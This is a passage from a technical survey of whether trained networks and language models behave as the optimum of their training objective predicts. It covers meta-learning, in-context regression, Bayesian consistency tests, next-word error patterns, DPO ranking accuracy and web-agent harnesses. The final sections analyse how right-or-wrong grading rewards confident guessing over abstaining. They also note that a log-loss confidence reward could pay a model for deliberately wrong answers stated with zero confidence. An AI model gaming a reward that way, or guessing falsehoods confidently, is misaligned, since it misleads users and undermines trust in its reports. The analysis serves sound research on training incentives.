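A theoretical paper from 2019 argued that networks trained to the optimum on such families of tasks would be Bayes-optimal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on 14 tasks whose optimum they could calculate. In ten, the network predicted the next observation, such as a coin toss or a number from a bell curve with an unknown centre. The other four were bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The best policy sometimes picks the machine that has paid less so far, because the agent may learn something useful about it.

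For each task, Mikulik and colleagues trained 10 recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, from different random starting points. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They compared the trained networks with the Bayes-optimal agent over 500 episodes. In the prediction tasks, they measured the distance between the networks' probabilities and the optimal agent's. In the bandit tasks, several policies can be equally good, so they compared total reward.

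The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agent. The training runs differed early on but converged to the same behaviour. This is a strong result for an optimality prediction because the researchers derived the target from the training program without fitting anything to the networks' outputs.

Mikulik and colleagues also tested under favourable conditions. They chose the size of the networks after preliminary experiments on how quickly different sizes learned, and they report that networks with too little memory could not perform optimally. They state the auxiliary assumptions that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training converges to it.

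The trained networks' internal states also partly matched the optimal agent's. For the coin, the optimal agent needs to remember only the number of heads and the number of tails. Mikulik and colleagues trained another network to translate the trained network's internal state into the optimal agent's, and the translated state usually led to the same output. Translating in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the trained networks kept distinctions that the task did not require. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the optimal agent in the same state but may leave the trained network in two different states, so the optimal agent's state does not determine which one the translator should produce. Training rewards only accurate predictions, so it does not push the network to merge the two states.

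*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models. It argues that a model trained to predict the next word should encode whatever in the text so far helps to predict the rest, and it reports that large language models encode the mixture of topics in a document. The evidence comes from probes, small models trained to read information out of a larger model's internal state. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In Mikulik and colleagues' bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well into the optimal agent's, probably because a large random network retains a trace of all its inputs. A successful probe is therefore more informative if the same probe fails on an untrained model.

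Mikulik and colleagues also ran networks trained on 20-step episodes for 30 steps, and the networks continued to behave like the optimal agent. But the paper shows this for only three illustrative episodes, so it is weak evidence about behaviour outside the training distribution.

### Networks that learned more than the optimum required

A training program might instead have only two coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the Bayes-optimal prediction is about 72%, because the second coin is probably the one in use. But this predictor does badly with a fair coin, because it gives no probability to any coin except the two in training. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, it predicts heads with a probability of about 30%, because the 30% coin is more likely than the 80% coin to produce that result. The formula for coins of any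 bias would give 50%, but it has a higher loss when training uses only the two coins.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied the same contrast in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. In each task, the target was a sum of eight inputs, weighted differently for each task, plus some noise. The network had to predict targets after seeing up to 15 earlier examples from the same task. They drew the weights for a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution and trained a transformer only on those tasks.

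They calculated the best predictor for two sets of tasks. For the training tasks, it averages the tasks' weights, giving more influence to tasks that fit the examples better. For all the tasks that the distribution could have produced, it is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that favours small weights. Only the first predictor minimises the training loss, however many tasks are in the training set.

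With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the first predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved away from that predictor and towards ridge regression. It became much better at new tasks, but its loss on the training tasks was higher than the minimum possible.

Unfinished training does not seem to explain this result when there are many training tasks. The main network saw 128 million sequences. With between about 1,000 and 16,000 tasks, further training moved it towards the optimum for the training tasks, as one would expect. But above a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more training made it more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold whether they increased the number of sequences per training step or the number of steps. A smaller network had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, which did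 not move when they trained it for four times as long.

They also considered whether the transformer had memorised the training tasks imprecisely. They built a predictor that replaced each training task with a range of similar tasks, and chose the width of that range to make predictions on new tasks as accurate as possible. The transformer still did better, so imprecise memorisation alone does not explain its performance.

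The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 2^14 tasks with 8 inputs to about 2^16 with 32. A stronger penalty on large parameters lowered the threshold, and making the smaller network deeper or wider raised it. An analyst who derived only the predictor with the lowest training loss would have missed the effects of the penalty and the network's size, because neither changes that predictor.

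Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the prior over training tasks. It is, however, very close to Bayes-optimal for the distribution from which they drew those tasks. A theorist who could choose between these priors after seeing the results could count the behaviour both above and below the threshold as a success. Raventós and colleagues specified the prior over training tasks, and the optimality prediction failed for that prior above the threshold.

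### Adding a cost for complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict when transformers would depart from the optimum. They found the same two kinds of behaviour in regression, classification and predicting balls drawn from urns. They call the best predictor for the training tasks the memorising predictor, and the best predictor for the wider distribution the generalising predictor.

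In their account, a network's output is a weighted average of the two. Memorising fits the training data better, but it requires a table of all the training tasks, so it is more complex. The log-odds of the weight on memorising are

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C.

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. C is the complexity penalty, log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the compressed sizes of the code and data for the memorising and generalising predictors. The constants α, β and γ depend on the task and the network.

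Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the first term grows and the network may start to memorise. The two predictors have equal weight when η is 0, which happens at

N* = (C/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

Adding training tasks lengthens the table, so C rises. It also tends to lower ΔL, because a large set of tasks covers most of what a new task might look like. If α were 0.5, doubling C and halving ΔL would delay the switch to memorising by a factor of 16.

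Whether this rescues the optimality prediction depends on how much of the formula Wurgaft and colleagues fixed before seeing the networks' behaviour. The formula's form comes from two earlier findings, that loss falls as a power of the amount of training and that networks favour simple solutions. They measured ΔL, K_M and K_G without using the networks' outputs, but chose α, β and γ to fit those outputs.

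The formula had little freedom, because its three constants had to fit many stages of 11 training runs, and it also did well in conditions outside the fit. Across all the network sizes, prompt lengths and task sizes that Wurgaft and colleagues tried, its outputs explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs in regression, agreed with them 92% of the time in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them in the urn task. The formula also gave a new prediction, that the time before a network switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The urn experiments supported this, although the last two switches came later than predicted. In those experiments, the researchers gradually reduced the size of the updates because they had found that this made the networks follow the formula more closely.

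The constant β is more of a concern. Wider networks memorised more, and the formula matched this only with a lower β. Refitting β for each width adjusts the formula to a change it did not predict. But β fell exponentially with width, so a researcher could fit that trend on narrow networks, use it to predict β for a wider one, and then test the formula with every term fixed in advance.

The formula also starts from two candidate strategies that earlier experiments had identified. It predicts how a network moves between them, but not which strategies would appear in an unfamiliar problem. Wurgaft and colleagues checked it only on the training tasks.

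The two groups disagree about what happens when networks train for a very long time on many tasks. Raventós and colleagues observed networks moving steadily towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks in the urn task slowly moved towards memorising, even with many tasks. Their formula implies that a network should eventually memorise unless the two predictors are so similar that the training time needed approaches infinity. No finite experiment can distinguish a network that will never switch to memorising from one that would switch if trained for longer. An engineer with a fixed training budget can still use either account to predict that a network trained on enough tasks will generalise.

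### Testing language models for Bayesian consistency

Researchers cannot calculate the Bayes-optimal predictor for a language model's training data because nobody can write down the process that generated it. They can still test for a property that Bayesian predictions must have under any prior, much as a revealed-preference test checks whether any utility function fits a set of choices. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for the martingale property, which applies when the order of the data carries no information, as with coin tosses.

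The property requires that a predictor's own guesses about missing data do not change its prediction on average. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the optimal predictor gives heads a probability of 4/6 on the fifth toss. If the fifth toss is heads, its prediction for the sixth rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, the prediction falls to 4/7. The average is

4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 4/6,

so imagining the fifth toss makes no difference. A predictor whose average drifted upwards would be growing more confident of heads without any new evidence.

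A predictor can pass this test without being optimal. Predicting the observed frequency passes, since 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, but has a higher expected loss than the optimal rule for this prior. A clear failure, however, rules out Bayesian prediction for data whose order does not matter.

Falck and colleagues gave six models prompts containing sequences of data and had them continue each sequence many times. The models were GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, all from 2023 or earlier. The data were coin tosses with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, numbers drawn from a bell curve, or descriptions of patients with and without a symptom and a disease. The researchers checked whether the average and the correlations in the continuations stayed constant, to within the range of variation that a Bayesian model showed in the same procedure.

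| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the range, except GPT-4 for two of the three biases |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear departures for every model tested except GPT-3.5, which departed in other settings |
| Patient descriptions | 80 | 40 | Departures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested |

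Falck and colleagues also measured how fast the models' uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank with more observed tosses. It shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than for a Bayesian predictor. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. These two had also done best on the martingale checks with coin tosses, while GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5. Falck and colleagues suggest that extra training to follow instructions may have weakened the martingale property.

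The failures on long continuations are the least informative. Falck and colleagues point out that a model with a small chance of going wrong at each step will probably do so at some point in a long sequence. If the chance is 1%, it goes wrong at least once in 22% of continuations of 25 tosses, and in 63% of continuations of 100. The failures on shorter sequences of numbers and patients are harder to explain by accumulated errors.

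Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. That seems right for the exact hypothesis they tested, in which the model treats the data as unordered. But it doesn't show that the models fell short of the optimum for their training text. Lists of numbers in real text often have an order, such as a trend or a repeating pattern, so even an ideal predictor of that text might take the order of a list in a prompt into account.

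### Errors derived from the next-word objective

A different approach is to predict which mistakes a language model will make. In *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the starting point is that language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of text from the internet. The title refers to traces of this training in tasks that look nothing like it. From the objective, McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions:

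- A model will do better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty.
- It will do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text.
- It will sometimes do better when the input is probable, but this effect will be weaker.

The second prediction comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so how common that output is should not matter. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some probability to several outputs. Suppose a coded sentence decodes to text ending in "a bridge of their owl". Based on the code alone, the model favours "owl" over "own" by nine to one, but "own" is 1,000 times more common in that position. Combining these odds favours "own" by about 111 to one.

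McCoy and colleagues use the training objective to predict the direction of a model's errors. This is not strictly an optimality prediction, because they assume that training has fallen short of the optimum. A perfect next-word predictor would decode the message correctly. They claim only that one kind of case will be harder than another, not that a model cannot do the harder one.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. In the shift ciphers, encoding a message moves each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

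| Task | Condition expected to be easier | Condition expected to be harder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3, used by Julius Caesar | Shift of 2 | 76% and 2% |
| Make a word from a list of words | Use first letters | Use second letters | 76% and 3% |
| Apply a linear function | Celsius to Fahrenheit | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% and 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | Reverse order | 80% and 32% |
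| Decode a shift of 13 | Answer is an ordinary sentence | Answer is jumbled words | 51% and 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | Answer is jumbled words | 97% and 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | Answer is an ordinary sentence | Answer is jumbled words | 83% and 28% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Input is an ordinary sentence | Input is jumbled words | 21% and 11% |

Many theories predict that practice helps, so some of these results do little to support this one in particular, but two further tests are more specific. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mention ascending and descending order about equally often. If frequency is what matters, GPT-4 should sort numbers about equally accurately in both directions, and it scored 82% in one and 80% in the other. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 is simply worse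 at sorting backwards.

The other test checked a prediction about which wrong answers the models would give. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of 100 ordinary sentences to make it unlikely but still grammatical, and then encoded the sentences. Both models restored the likelier word more often than they decoded the unlikely one. For example, one sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". GPT-4 could hardly decode sentences encoded with a shift of 10, and it sometimes produced famous quotations instead, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. This also fits the derivation, because a model that gets almost no information from the input has to rely on what is common in general.

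In one result that went against the prediction about common tasks, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13. A shift of 13 is by far the most common on the web because people use it to hide spoilers in forums. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data contained a different mix of documents from the public collection in which they counted the ciphers. This is possible, but the same explanation could account for almost any mismatch between frequency and accuracy. To rule it out, researchers would have to count the examples of each shift in GPT-4's training data.

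McCoy and colleagues also left later stages of training for future work. Those stages have their own objectives, such as exam-style grading that might encourage guessing, and they make up a much larger share of training in recent models.

### The same tests on reasoning models

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, having trained it with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. It was much more accurate than earlier models, but it still did better when the correct output was more probable. When decoding ciphers, it scored 92% on the most probable answers and 47% on the least probable. In all four tasks used to test this effect, it also tended to generate more text before giving an improbable answer.

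The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had almost vanished, but mainly where o1 was getting nearly everything right, so McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1 was again better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded a cipher with a shift of 13 better than one with a shift of 12 when the answers were less probable. Even when accuracy was almost equal, the length of o1's reasoning could differ. It scored 100% when making words from first letters and 99.9% when using second letters, but generated far more text for the second task.

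McCoy and colleagues regard these results as support for their approach, because o1's training probably included both next-word prediction and reasoning. This success is weaker than the original one because the approach does not specify how much influence each stage of training has. If the effects had disappeared completely, McCoy and colleagues could have said that the reasoning stage had outweighed next-word prediction. Researchers could make the prediction riskier by estimating in advance how much the effects should shrink with a given amount of reasoning training.

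Such effects are harder to measure in recent models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a check in which six models counted letters. In 3,000 attempts per setting, accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models were each right all 500 times in both settings. When a model makes no mistakes, researchers can't use its accuracy to tell whether rare answers are harder for it, so they need harder tasks or another measure, such as the length of its reasoning.

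*Counting on Thinking* (2026) asked seven models which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. As with coin tosses, only the totals matter, so the correct rule gives every position the same weight. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had far more influence than the rest. In most conditions, the models' average log loss was worse than that of a 50/50 guess, which means they were often confident and wrong. When they reasoned first, the weights became nearly equal and the loss fell.

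These two experiments did not vary how common the correct answer was, so they do not show whether the effect of output probability persists in the newest models. They do show that the same model can be close to or far from the correct rule depending on whether it reasons before answering. A prediction about a current language model therefore has to specify how much the model reasons, as well as its objective and training data.

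## Language models compared with the exact optimum of their fine-tuning objective

Nobody can calculate the best possible predictor of internet text, but the optimum of a later training stage, called fine-tuning, can often be written as a short formula. In fine-tuning, engineers train a model that already writes fluently to give better answers. They often reward good answers and subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the reference model. One reason for the penalty is that an imperfect reward can overrate strange text. The optimum depends only on the reward, the size of the penalty and the reference model's probabilities, so researchers who have all three can calculate what the trained model should do.

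### The optimum of a penalised reward

For a single prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, π(y) the probability that the trained policy gives it, and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximise the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

over the answers that the policy produces. The number β sets the price of departing from the reference model. The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

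The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the total of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The policy affects only the second term, and that term is zero only when π equals π*.

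Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The optimal policy gives B 11% of the time if β is 10, 23% if β is 1 and 99.96% if β is 0.1, so the reward alone is not enough to predict the model's behaviour.

Unlike many of the rewards in earlier examples, this objective has a single optimum. Two answers with the same reward keep the proportions they had in the reference model, and an answer that the reference model never gives stays at zero. (The reward is still not identifiable from the policy, since adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.)

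The formula also shows when fine-tuning should make answers less varied. Suppose the reference model chooses equally among ten answers, and one of them has a reward 0.3 higher than the rest. If β is 0.05, the optimum multiplies that answer's odds by e^6, or about 403, and gives it 98% of the time. A model that keeps repeating one answer may therefore be at the optimum. But if all ten answers had the same reward, the optimum would keep them equally common, and a model that kept repeating one would not be at the optimum.

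### From raters' votes to a prediction

For open-ended answers, the reward usually comes from preference data, in which raters see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, and a share α = 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) of raters prefer the first. The score difference r₁ − r₂ is then log(α/(1 − α)).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers first use these data to train a reward model that predicts the raters' choices, and then train the language model to maximise the predicted reward minus the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The formula for the optimum implies that any policy π is optimal for the reward β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so DPO adjusts the policy until this implied reward predicts the raters' choices. With perfect data and perfect optimisation, both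 methods produce the same policy.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, used this optimum to predict how a fine-tuned model should rank two answers. If w is the answer that most raters prefer and l is the other one, then

π*(w)/π*(l) = π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

If 80% of raters prefer w to l, then α/(1 − α) is 4. Training should multiply the odds of w over l by 4^10, or about a million, when β = 0.1, but only by 4 when β = 1. If l is a hundred times more likely than w under the reference model, the optimal policy corrects this ranking when β = 0.1 but not when β = 1.

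A model's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the other. The idealised ranking accuracy is the share that the optimal policy would rank correctly, as calculated from the formula. It can be below 100% because the penalty preserves some of the reference model's mistakes.

### How four chat models compared with the ideal

Calculating the ideal requires the share of raters who preferred each answer, which most datasets do not report. Chen and colleagues therefore used validation data from AlpacaFarm, which records the individual votes of four raters. They tested four open models, all now old, with about 7 billion parameters each, and calculated each ideal for five values of β from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the median ideal, with the range in brackets, and leaves out ties between raters.

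| Model | Observed, unadjusted | Ideal, unadjusted | Observed, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% (90–100%) | 54% | 98% (86–100%) |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% (67–100%) | 54% | 73% (73–97%) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |

The models scored 19 to 59 percentage points below the median ideal. Without the adjustment for length, they did worse than chance.

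Length explains the below-chance scores. Raters usually prefer the longer answer, but longer answers are usually less likely because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of one half, 20 extra tokens make an answer 2^20 (about a million) times less likely. When β is 0.1, an 80% majority of raters raises the odds of the preferred answer by the same factor, so the two effects would cancel exactly.

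The adjusted figures compare the average probability per token, which removes most of the effect of length. But the training objective uses the probability of the whole answer, so the adjusted ideal is not strictly the optimum of that objective. Chen and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to sample text from the adjusted probabilities, so we may learn little from them about what a model writes.

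The unadjusted ideals look too high. For any pair with a majority, a larger β makes it harder for the optimum to correct a wrong ranking, so the lowest ideal must come from β = 10. At that value, even a unanimous vote only doubles the odds, because Chen and colleagues treat a vote of four to none as odds of about 1,000 to 1, and 1,000^0.1 is about 2. The optimum can therefore correct a wrong ranking only if the two answers' likelihoods were within a factor of two. The untuned versions of these models rank only 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly, so to reach 90%, the optimum would have to correct more than four-fifths of the wrong rankings. It is hard to believe that so many pairs of whole answers had likelihoods that close, given how much 20 extra tokens can change a likelihood.

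Having only four raters adds more uncertainty. If 80% of all raters would prefer an answer, four of them will all prefer it 41% of the time, and the formula will then use odds of about 1,000 instead of 4. When raters in general are evenly divided, there is no correct ranking for the model to learn, but four of them will still produce a majority in five cases out of eight.

The formula describes a model trained to perfection on these particular pairs, but Chen and colleagues used them only as validation data. They note that training data is undocumented for many models. A model could reach the optimum for its own training pairs and still rank these pairs badly if what it learned did not generalize to them.

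A comparison with untuned models avoids most of these problems. On the same data, Zephyr's unadjusted accuracy rose from 41.5% before preference training to 42.1% after, and Tulu's rose from 41.9% to 42.1%. For all four models, the tuned and untuned versions differed by about two percentage points or less, with or without the adjustment. GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 40.2%. The exact size of the gap is doubtful, but preference training clearly did little to change how these models ranked the answers.

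### Why DPO rarely reverses a ranking

To find out whether unfamiliar data explained the result, Chen and colleagues trained their own models with DPO and tested them on the training pairs. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each, on a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

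The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and m is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the other one. At the start m is 0, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the reference model ranks it correctly or incorrectly. Training can lower the loss without changing the ranking accuracy, by widening the log-odds gap in a correctly ranked pair or by narrowing the gap in a wrongly ranked pair without reversing it.

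If the reference model's log-odds favour the wrong answer by c, the ranking becomes correct only when m reaches c. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the loss falls to −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, a pair that the reference model gets wrong by a factor of 100 (c ≈ 4.6) has to reach a loss of about 0.49, which is fairly easy. A pair with c = 50 has to reach 0.0067, about 1% of the starting loss. The pair's weight in the gradient, which is proportional to 1 − σ(βm), is by then about 75 times smaller than at the start.

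The optimal policy should still rank some of these pairs incorrectly. For c = 50 and β = 0.1, it corrects the ranking only if more than 99.3% of raters prefer the answer labeled as preferred. The dataset has only one rater per pair, so we can't tell how many of the uncorrected pairs the optimal policy would correct. If we treated each vote as unanimous, the optimal odds would be infinite, and no finite amount of training would reach them.

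Early stopping also contributes. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss after the first of five passes through the data, but ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that. An engineer who wants a model that works well on new data has good reason to stop training before the model reaches the optimum for the training pairs. Doing so deliberately breaks the third step of the four-step inference from signal to behaviour.

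A model with low ranking accuracy can still write well. Chen and colleagues also measured Pythia's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to a baseline's. Early in training, the win rate and the ranking accuracy rose together. Later the win rate fell, even though the ranking accuracy was still rising and the loss on test data was still falling. Ranking accuracy is measured on pairs of answers that somebody else supplied, and the model may be unlikely to write either of them. Predictions about what users will see therefore need to be tested on the model's own answers.

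### Web agents with a solvable optimum

Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, later removed most of these difficulties by using tasks small enough to solve exactly. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, to complete simple web tasks such as clicking the right elements on a page. They built six harnesses, each made up of the prompts, tools and control code that present the page to the model and carry out its actions. The prompt listed every possible action with one token for each, so they could read the policy directly from the model's next-token probabilities.

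When a task takes several steps, the optimum has the same form as before, but the reward of an answer becomes the long-term value of an action:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) × exp(Q*(s,a)/τ).

Here τ plays the role of β, and Q*(s,a) is the highest expected total of discounted future rewards, minus future penalties, after taking action a in state s. Mu and colleagues calculated Q* exactly and compared the resulting policy with the trained one. They measured the average squared difference between the two policies' log-probabilities, after subtracting the mean at each decision.

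Training reduced this difference by 69% to 90% across the six harnesses, and by as much on tasks that the model had not trained on. Mu and colleagues also tested all six trained models under every harness, and the model trained under a given harness was always the closest to that harness's optimum. A general improvement at web tasks would not explain this pattern.

Mu and colleagues found much better agreement than Chen and colleagues did, but under much more favourable conditions. The reward depended only on whether the task succeeded, so there was no disagreement among raters. Every action was one token long, so length could not matter. Mu and colleagues also calculated each update exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

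The agreement did not hold when Mu and colleagues changed the layout of the model's input, which presented each page as a list of labelled fields, such as the instruction and the available actions. They kept the reward, the effects of actions and the reference probabilities the same, so the optimal policy could not change.

| Presentation | Decisions whose top choice changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
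| Original | 0% | 85.0% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 19.2% |
| Actions shown as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% |
| Action codes shifted | 27.7% | 57.1% |
| Action codes reversed | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| Action codes shuffled | 25.3% | 67.6% |

In the original layout, the model earned 0.423 out of a possible 0.438 on its training objective. With the fields reversed, it failed at four tasks out of five, even though the optimal choices are the same in every row of the table. The near-optimal score in the original layout was therefore not enough to show that the model had learned to solve the tasks. The optimum described the trained policy well only on prompts that looked like the training prompts.

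#### Predicting the gains from further training

The earlier derivation split the objective into β log Z, which the policy cannot affect, and a loss for departing from the optimum. Mu and colleagues extend this split to several steps. In their version, a model's return equals a ceiling minus a mismatch. The ceiling is the best return any policy could get under the harness, and the mismatch is the total loss over the model's decisions.

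This gives a prediction about switching harnesses. One new harness let the model make two clicks per decision. This raised the ceiling slightly, but the mismatch grew about ten times as much as the ceiling did, so the model did worse at first. After further training under the new harness, it outperformed both its earlier version and a copy given the same amount of training under the old harness.

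To predict such gains, Mu and colleagues started with the new harness's ceiling and subtracted the mismatch that remained in a model trained under that harness from the start. They then subtracted the model's return under the old harness. For example, if the new ceiling was 0.46, the remaining mismatch was 0.01 and the old return was 0.42, the predicted gain would be 0.03.

Mu and colleagues tested this on nine switches that initially made a model worse but could in principle make it better. All seven switches that raised the ceiling led to a gain after training, and the two that lowered it did not. They had recorded eight of the nine predictions in advance. These were correct about the direction of every change and almost correct about the order of the sizes, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The model's initial loss of return, which engineers might otherwise have used to reject the new harness,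 had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the gains.

Mu and colleagues measured how far training usually fell short of the optimum and included that shortfall in the forecasts.

The evidence about realistic agents is weaker. Qwen3.5-9B scored between 47.9% and 64.1% under five coding harnesses. The optimum for open-ended coding cannot be calculated, so a stronger model, GPT-5.6luna, was used in its place. Subtracting the estimated mismatch from the estimated ceiling ranked all five harnesses correctly, but the estimates came from only three tasks, and the top two harnesses were almost tied, at 0.297 and 0.296. The result should equal the probability of success, yet one estimate was negative (−0.168). The stronger model may be good enough to rank harnesses, but these numbers do not measure the true optimum.

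### Grading rules that make guessing optimal

When a grader marks answers as right or wrong, we can often work out the best behaviour without a reference model. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model assigns probability p to its best answer being right, its expected score is p for answering and 0 for abstaining. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even when the question is a stranger's birthday and a random date is right about one time in 365.

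In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this rule helps explain why language models state falsehoods confidently. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also prove that abstaining is never optimal under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Giving the model a search engine does not change this, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search fails.

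A penalty for errors changes the optimum. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question, so that a single rule, answering only when confidence exceeds the stated threshold, is optimal for every threshold.

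"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten popular benchmarks treat uncertainty. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements. This survey measured the incentives in the tests, not their effect on models. To conclude that these incentives affect a model's behaviour, we also have to assume that developers train models on similar grading or select the versions that score well. That is plausible, but the main text reports no experiment in which the researchers changed the grading and then trained a model.

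Kalai and colleagues also derive a prediction about models before fine-tuning. They prove that if birthdays follow no pattern and 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a weakly calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model is weakly calibrated if the total probability it gives to its likelier outputs matches how often such outputs occur in the training text. The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

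This prediction requires only a local condition, not that training reach the best possible policy. If a model were not calibrated in this sense, scaling the probabilities of its likelier outputs up or down would reduce the loss, and training should normally find this simple improvement. By contrast, a model that exactly matched a source of true statements would make no errors, but it would need an impractical amount of data. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. This fits their account, but reinforcement learning changed many things about GPT-4 at once.

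### Training with a reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward and trained models on the new one. Each model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. A wrong answer therefore earns −1 if q is 1 and 0 if q is 0.

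If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest, at p², when q equals p. Since p² rises with p, the optimal policy gives the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that it is right.

Both parts of the reward matter, because with the Brier score alone a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier score with the log loss from the coin examples could also favor deliberate errors. A model with a 50% chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an honest attempt, but could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.

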